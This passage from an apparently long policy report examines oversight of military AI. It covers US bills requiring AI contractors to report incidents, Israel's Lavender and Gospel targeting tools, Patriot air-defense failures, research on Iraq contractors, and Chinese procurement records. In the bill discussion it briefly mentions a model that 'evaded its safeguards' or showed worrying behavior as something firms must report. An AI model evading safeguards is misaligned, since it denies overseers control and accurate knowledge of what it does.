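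The $100 million threshold excludes small firms, but it is unclear which large firms it covers. The four labs' 2025 agreements all qualify if the rules count an agreement's ceiling, but none do if the rules count the money committed at signing. A lab whose model reaches the military through an integrator, as Claude did through Palantir, might have no large Pentagon contract of its own. The start-up that trained the brigade's vehicle classifier would almost certainly be exempt.

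Gillibrand had introduced a broader bill in June, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). The two bills set the same deadlines but differ on who must report and to whom.

| | Banks-Gillibrand bill (October) | Gillibrand's own bill (June) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must report | Companies with Pentagon AI deals of $100 million or more, with other conditions | Any company that develops or provides a frontier model to the Department, under a contract or "other agreement" |
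| Theft or sabotage of a model | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Serious vulnerabilities and worrying behavior | Within seven days | Within seven days |
| Regular certification | At least every 90 days | None in the reporting rules |
| Who receives the reports | The Pentagon | The Pentagon, which must notify the armed services committees within seven days |

The difference in the last row matters most to Congress. Under the October bill, companies would report to the Pentagon, and a committee that wanted the reports would have to rely on the Pentagon to pass them on. Under the June bill, the Pentagon would have to notify both armed services committees of each incident, whether a company reported it or the Pentagon found it first. The June bill also covers OTAs, the type of agreement the labs have.

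Congress would learn little from either set of company reports about how the military uses a model. The companies would report thefts, flaws and strange behavior. Anthropic's chief executive has said he does not know exactly how the military used Claude in Iran. If a school stays on a target list because of an old database entry, that is not clearly a flaw in anybody's model.

The June bill tries to cover use separately. It classes several kinds of AI as "high-consequence", including software that recommends targets for lethal strikes. An official at least as senior as an undersecretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to confirm in writing that the Department had done realistic testing, a legal review and several other checks, and that the system kept logs for later investigation. The Department would then notify the armed services committees at least 15 days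 before first using that kind of AI in operations. The notice would summarize the tests, the safeguards and the system's intended missions, and name the people accountable for the system. In extraordinary circumstances, the Department could send the notice up to 48 hours after the first use, with an explanation.

This would have given lawmakers a chance to ask about AI targeting before the Iran campaign began. But the duty applies to the first deployment of a "category" of application. Once the Department had notified Congress about target recommendation in general, it might not have to do so again when it replaced Claude with another company's model, even though the new model could make quite different mistakes.

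Another problem is that the June bill sends the reports first to the undersecretary for research and engineering. That office already has conflicting roles in approving military AI, and the reports would often contain bad news about its own choices. It could not keep them to itself, however, because the defense secretary would have to send each report to the contracting officer, the NSA's AI security center and Cyber Command, among others.

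Companies have their own reasons to report as little as they can. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling gave the Pentagon wide discretion to treat a supplier as a risk, and a report that a model had evaded its safeguards would be strong evidence for doing so. The June bill would have the Department publish examples and guidance to encourage good-faith reporting, but it includes no guarantee that an honest report won't count against the company that files it.

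House members have also considered a version with no mandatory reports from contractors. In June Representative Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, offered an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), published by the House Rules Committee, that would have the Pentagon write voluntary guidance for AI contractors on insider threats and espionage. Congress would get an unclassified report by July 2028 on the risks the Pentagon had found and the gaps that remained.

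## Is there more oversight when the military builds AI without tech companies?

When technology companies supplied military AI, their staff, rivals and lawyers made some of it public. Judging how much of this disclosure depended on the companies requires looking at systems that militaries got without them. Israel's army reportedly built two targeting tools itself, Lavender and the Gospel. The US Patriot air defense system comes from Raytheon, a traditional weapons maker. The Chinese military's purchasing notices and research on private guards in Iraq provide less direct evidence.

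### Lavender and the Gospel

On April 3, 2024, the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call described an AI system called Lavender, which the army was using in Gaza to identify people to kill. Their sources were six anonymous intelligence officers who had served during the war and worked with AI targeting. The publications also shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, according to Fortune (2024).

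The officers disclosed the kind of numbers that armies and companies rarely publish. The reporter Yuval Abraham told Democracy Now! that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Early in the war, officers could adopt its lists without checking why it had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. In a passage reprinted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was male. The officers knew that about 10 percent of Lavender's choices were errors.

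If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 names, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. At 20 seconds each, one person could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours. If a company had supplied Lavender to the US military, the business-secrets exemption might have kept the error rate from being released under FOIA.

The public had learned a few months earlier of the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, which suggests buildings and other objects to strike. +972 reported that it generated targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory", according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. A 2021 book, *The Human-Machine Team*, had already described the thinking behind such systems. Its pseudonymous author wanted a machine that could remove the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.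 He turned out to be the head of Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that later stored Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) responded with a public explanation in June 2024, which it updated in October 2026. It confirmed that both tools exist and that it first used Habsora in an operation in 2021. It described Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that connects existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and denied that either tool selects targets. Under its rules, a human analyst must identify each target, an authorized intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike. Neither tool may be the only basis for choosing a target.

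Both accounts could be accurate, since the army describes what its procedures require, while the six officers describe what people did during the first weeks of a war. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the army did not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. It also presents the case for the army's side from the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who argue that such tools are only "a very preliminary" part of the process.

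The officers' account is more specific, but it comes from six anonymous people speaking to one group of reporters, and 20 seconds may have been typical of only some teams. The army could help settle the question by publishing how long analysts spend on a suggestion and how many they reject, but its explanation includes neither figure. It later told The Washington Post that the tools had, if anything, "minimized collateral damage", according to The Jerusalem Post, but outsiders cannot check that claim without the underlying numbers.

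Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) covers Lavender, the Gospel and two other tools, including one for monitoring evacuations. Even with the leaks, the group acknowledged in *Gaza*, a shorter statement on the same research, that it could not document when and where the army was using the tools. The public therefore knows a good deal about how Lavender reportedly worked but cannot confidently connect it to a particular strike. Nor can the public confidently connect Claude to the strike on the school in Minab.

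Israel has institutions that could oversee the army's use of AI. In 2006 its Supreme Court ruled that the army must carefully verify a person's identity and activities before a targeted killing, and that an independent investigation must follow. The state comptroller can audit the army, and a parliamentary committee questions its commanders, mostly behind closed doors. There is no public sign that any of them has reviewed Lavender or the Gospel, though a secret review is possible. The army says it intends to keep using such technology.

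Because the Israeli army built Lavender itself, no supplier could withdraw it. But the army did not need a company's consent to describe the software, whereas the Pentagon reportedly needed Google's consent to describe the company's part in Project Maven. The army could choose how much to disclose, and it disclosed the approval steps but not the results.

### Patriot, from a traditional weapons maker

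Raytheon built Patriot for the US Army to shoot down aircraft and missiles. Its software follows fixed rules instead of learning from data, so not everyone would call it AI. But it classifies approaching objects, much as a targeting AI would, and in automatic mode it can fire without a person's approval. Its failures are also unusually well documented.

During the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush told workers at a Raytheon plant that Patriot had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scud missiles it had engaged. GAO examined the evidence for Congress and reported in September 1992 that only about 9 percent of the engagements had the strongest kind of evidence that Patriot had destroyed a warhead. The Army had not collected the data to know whether the rest had succeeded. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, studied television footage of the interceptions and concluded that Patriot had performed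 badly. He needed no clearance or contract to do this analysis, which the Army and Raytheon disputed.

GAO also explained Patriot's worst failure, on February 25, 1991, when a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A small error in how Patriot's software calculated time grew the longer the system ran. The battery in Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its radar was looking for the missile nearly 700 meters from the right place. Israel had warned the Army about the problem two weeks earlier, and the corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

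In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. A British inquiry published in May 2004 found that the U.S. Army trained Patriot crews to trust the system. In January 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, released a summary of its own review and recommended giving operators more control.

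Congress and the public learned from official reports, not a leak, what had gone wrong with Patriot, why, and what the Army should change. The Pentagon's operational testing office has also described Patriot's tests in unclassified yearly reports to Congress.

Oversight of Patriot probably depended as much on who died as on who had built the system. Patriot's failures killed American soldiers and allied airmen, whose families had elected representatives who could demand answers. The people killed in Gaza and Minab had no representatives in the Israeli parliament or the US Congress. Patriot was also an established program with its own budget, and auditors could test a claim that a president had made about it. All of these conditions could also exist for a system built with technology companies.

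### What happened when companies replaced soldiers

Researchers have studied in some detail how hiring companies for military work affects oversight, because the United States did so on a large scale in Iraq. By August 2008 about 190,000 contractors were working there for the US government, more than the number of troops. They guarded buildings, cooked, translated and interrogated prisoners.

In *Private Security and Democracy* (2010), the political scientists Deborah Avant and Lee Sigelman used their own data to compare private forces with troops. They asked whether hiring companies weakened things democracies are supposed to have, such as constitutional checks on the executive, openness about policy, and public consent to war. Avant laid out the argument and much of the evidence in *The Mercenary Debate* (The American Interest, 2009).

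She measured press coverage by counting articles in The New York Times. From the start of the war through early 2007, the paper ran 47 articles mentioning American soldiers or troops for every one mentioning contractors or private security firms. In a radio interview for On the Media's *Have Gun Will Travel*, she put the ratio at about ten to one, perhaps because she counted mentions differently. By either count, contractors got far less coverage than their numbers would suggest.

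Other counts of the coverage gave similar results. Pew Research Center (2007) found 105 stories in 29 large news outlets that dealt with private security companies beyond reporting a death or injury, an average of fewer than four per outlet. Two newspapers near the headquarters of the security company Blackwater published many more. The News & Observer ran 75 stories mentioning the firm and the Virginian-Pilot ran 83, according to Pew Research Center's *A Media Mystery* (2007). But only about a quarter of that coverage concerned the use of such companies as private military forces. The Virginian-Pilot mainly covered Blackwater as a local business, and the News & Observer often wrote about billing.

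Congress also knew less about contractors than about troops. It has to authorize troop deployments, but the executive branch can send contractors without asking, or even telling, Congress. Avant contrasts the fierce debate over President Bush's plan to send 20,000 more troops in 2007 with a larger increase in contractors in the spring of 2004, which hardly anyone noticed. Many of the reports to Congress did not break information down by company or contract. The Pentagon did not start collecting data on its private security contractors until the second half of 2007, more than four years into the war, according to a Congressional Research Service analysis in Eurasia Review's *Private Security Companies Working For The U.S. Government*.

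In an experiment, Avant had people read mock news stories about the deaths of either soldiers or contractors. Readers thought soldiers were motivated mainly by patriotism and contractors by money. Yet they were just as sad and angry about the contractors' deaths, even when the contractors were foreigners, and the two kinds of story had nearly identical effects on support for the war, according to UCI News' *Guns for hire* (2007). Avant's public accounts do not give the experiment's size, and a small experiment could have missed a difference. Still, the results suggest that Americans paid little attention to contractors because they heard little about them, not because they didn't care.

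*Dead Contractors* (Schooner and Swan, 2012) came to a similar conclusion from casualty figures. Contractors were dying at rates similar to those of soldiers, and sometimes higher, but the military's count did not include their deaths. Schooner and Swan argue that contractors were replacing soldiers largely out of sight of the public and possibly of Congress.

Other scholars are less critical. Sullivan (2010), in *Private Force / Public Goods*, argues that privatization fits well with democratic principles and is more transparent than people assume when compared with the alternatives actually available to a government. Avant herself later called the record on accountability and effectiveness "a mixed bag" in *Military Contractors & the American Way of War* (Avant and de Nevers, 2011).

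Only some of these findings carry over from guards to software:

| What researchers found in Iraq | Does it apply to military AI? |
| --- | --- |
| The press covered troops far more than contractors | Probably not. Reporters write much more about OpenAI and Google than about Army programmers |
| Congress lacked data on individual companies and contracts | Largely yes, especially for OTAs and subcontracts |
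| Officials often refused FOIA requests because the information belonged to a company | Yes, and the Supreme Court has since made such refusals easier |
| Readers cared equally about soldiers' and contractors' deaths | Unclear. The experiment was about the people who die, not about who built a weapon |

Hiring companies to write military software removes much less scrutiny than replacing soldiers with contractors did. Soldiers are the most visible part of the armed forces. Reporters travel with them, Congress debates how many to send, and television programs list their names when they die. Army programmers have never received this kind of attention, and much of their work is classified.

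Software can also reduce scrutiny no matter who supplies it. If Maven lets a small team do the work of a very large one, far fewer people see how the military chooses its targets and could later describe it to a reporter.

### Reading the Chinese military's shopping list

China has no free press or independent parliament to question its army, but outsiders have learned a lot about its military AI from public purchasing records. In 2021 Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts, drawn from more than 66,000 purchasing records that Chinese military units and state-owned defense companies had published in 2020. Most of the 273 suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010. The researchers estimated that the military was probably spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI,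 and found that it was most interested in uses such as intelligence analysis, predicting equipment failures, and target recognition for autonomous vehicles.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) uses a larger set of 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards in 2023 and 2024. It identifies 1,560 winning organizations and looks closely at the 338 that won at least twice. Nearly three-quarters of these were companies that did not report any state ownership, though some probably have ties to the state that they do not mention. But eleven of the top fifteen winners were state-owned companies or research institutions linked to the defense sector.

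That last result shows that a purchase leaves a public record whether or not the seller is a technology company. State-owned arms makers appear in the notices alongside start-ups. As in the United States, software that the military's own staff wrote would probably leave no such record.

Researchers have since used similar records to ask more specific questions. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, read thousands of the Chinese military's requests for proposals, which describe what it wants in more detail than award notices do. They found requests for software to support tactical decisions, including targeting. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* traces the military's purchases of tools built on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, and finds that private firms are the leading suppliers.

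These records exclude classified purchases, and the 2025 study also lacks a set of contracts from January to April 2023. Only 2,090 of its notices give a price, totaling $535.5 million over two years, or an average of about $256,000 each. The total is roughly a third of what the earlier study estimated the military spent in a single year. The two studies define AI spending differently, but the gap suggests that the public notices cover mostly small contracts. Readers also can't tell from an award notice whether the product works or how a unit uses it.

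The notices also don't give anyone outside the Chinese government a way to change a system. American researchers read them partly to advise Washington on sanctions and export controls, and found in 2021 that US restrictions named only 8 percent of the AI suppliers. Those restrictions may put pressure on some firms, but they are one government's attempt to weaken a rival's military, not oversight by that military's own citizens.

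The Chinese military polices its suppliers. It took at least 21 enforcement actions connected with cybersecurity vendors between 2021 and 2026, according to research by the firm Natto Thoughts reported in SecurityWeek's *China's Top Cybersecurity Firms Hit by Mounting Military Procurement Bans*. The actions concerned bidding misconduct, not faulty products.

After foreigners began to use the data, the Chinese authorities restricted or cut off overseas access to several kinds of database, including procurement documents, according to a 2023 Wall Street Journal report quoted by investingLive. The studies that had caught Beijing's attention included a CSET paper that used thousands of purchasing records to examine the Chinese military's access to American-designed chips, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China Limits Data After US Research Spurred Alarm, WSJ Says*.

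The closing was only partial, since researchers could still collect notices from the following years. But it resembles Maven's reported exemption from FOIA after the Google controversy. In both countries, the state made records harder to get after outsiders had used information to embarrass it, so commercial records stay available only as long as the government allows it.

### How much can these cases prove?

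Two Israeli tools and one American air defense system are a thin basis for saying what happens when a military does without technology companies. The best evidence on Patriot is between 20 and 35 years old, so it predates Hegseth's cuts to the testing office and the Pentagon's growing use of OTAs. A missile that misses or hits a friendly plane is also much harder to hide than a bad recommendation on a classified screen.

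National differences could explain some of the results. Israel calls up large numbers of reservists who return to civilian life, so its intelligence units may have more people willing to talk to reporters than American units do. Israeli media must also submit many security stories to a military censor, so the published account may leave out some of what the sources said.

Leaks are a biased sample of what happens inside any organization. The officers who described Lavender were presumably troubled by it and had little reason to dwell on cases where an analyst rejected a name. The Google employees who leaked documents about Maven also tended to oppose the contract. There may never be a leak about a system that works well, one whose users all approve of it, or a terrible one with a small and loyal staff.

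The fairest available comparison is between two systems used by the Israeli army, Lavender and Unit 8200's archive of phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. +972 exposed both through Israeli intelligence sources, but only in the Microsoft case did company documents leak and someone outside the army cut off part of the service. We would expect this difference if a supplier adds both evidence and a way to object. However, this is only one pair of systems, they did different jobs, and the storage provider was easier for the army to replace than Lavender would have been.
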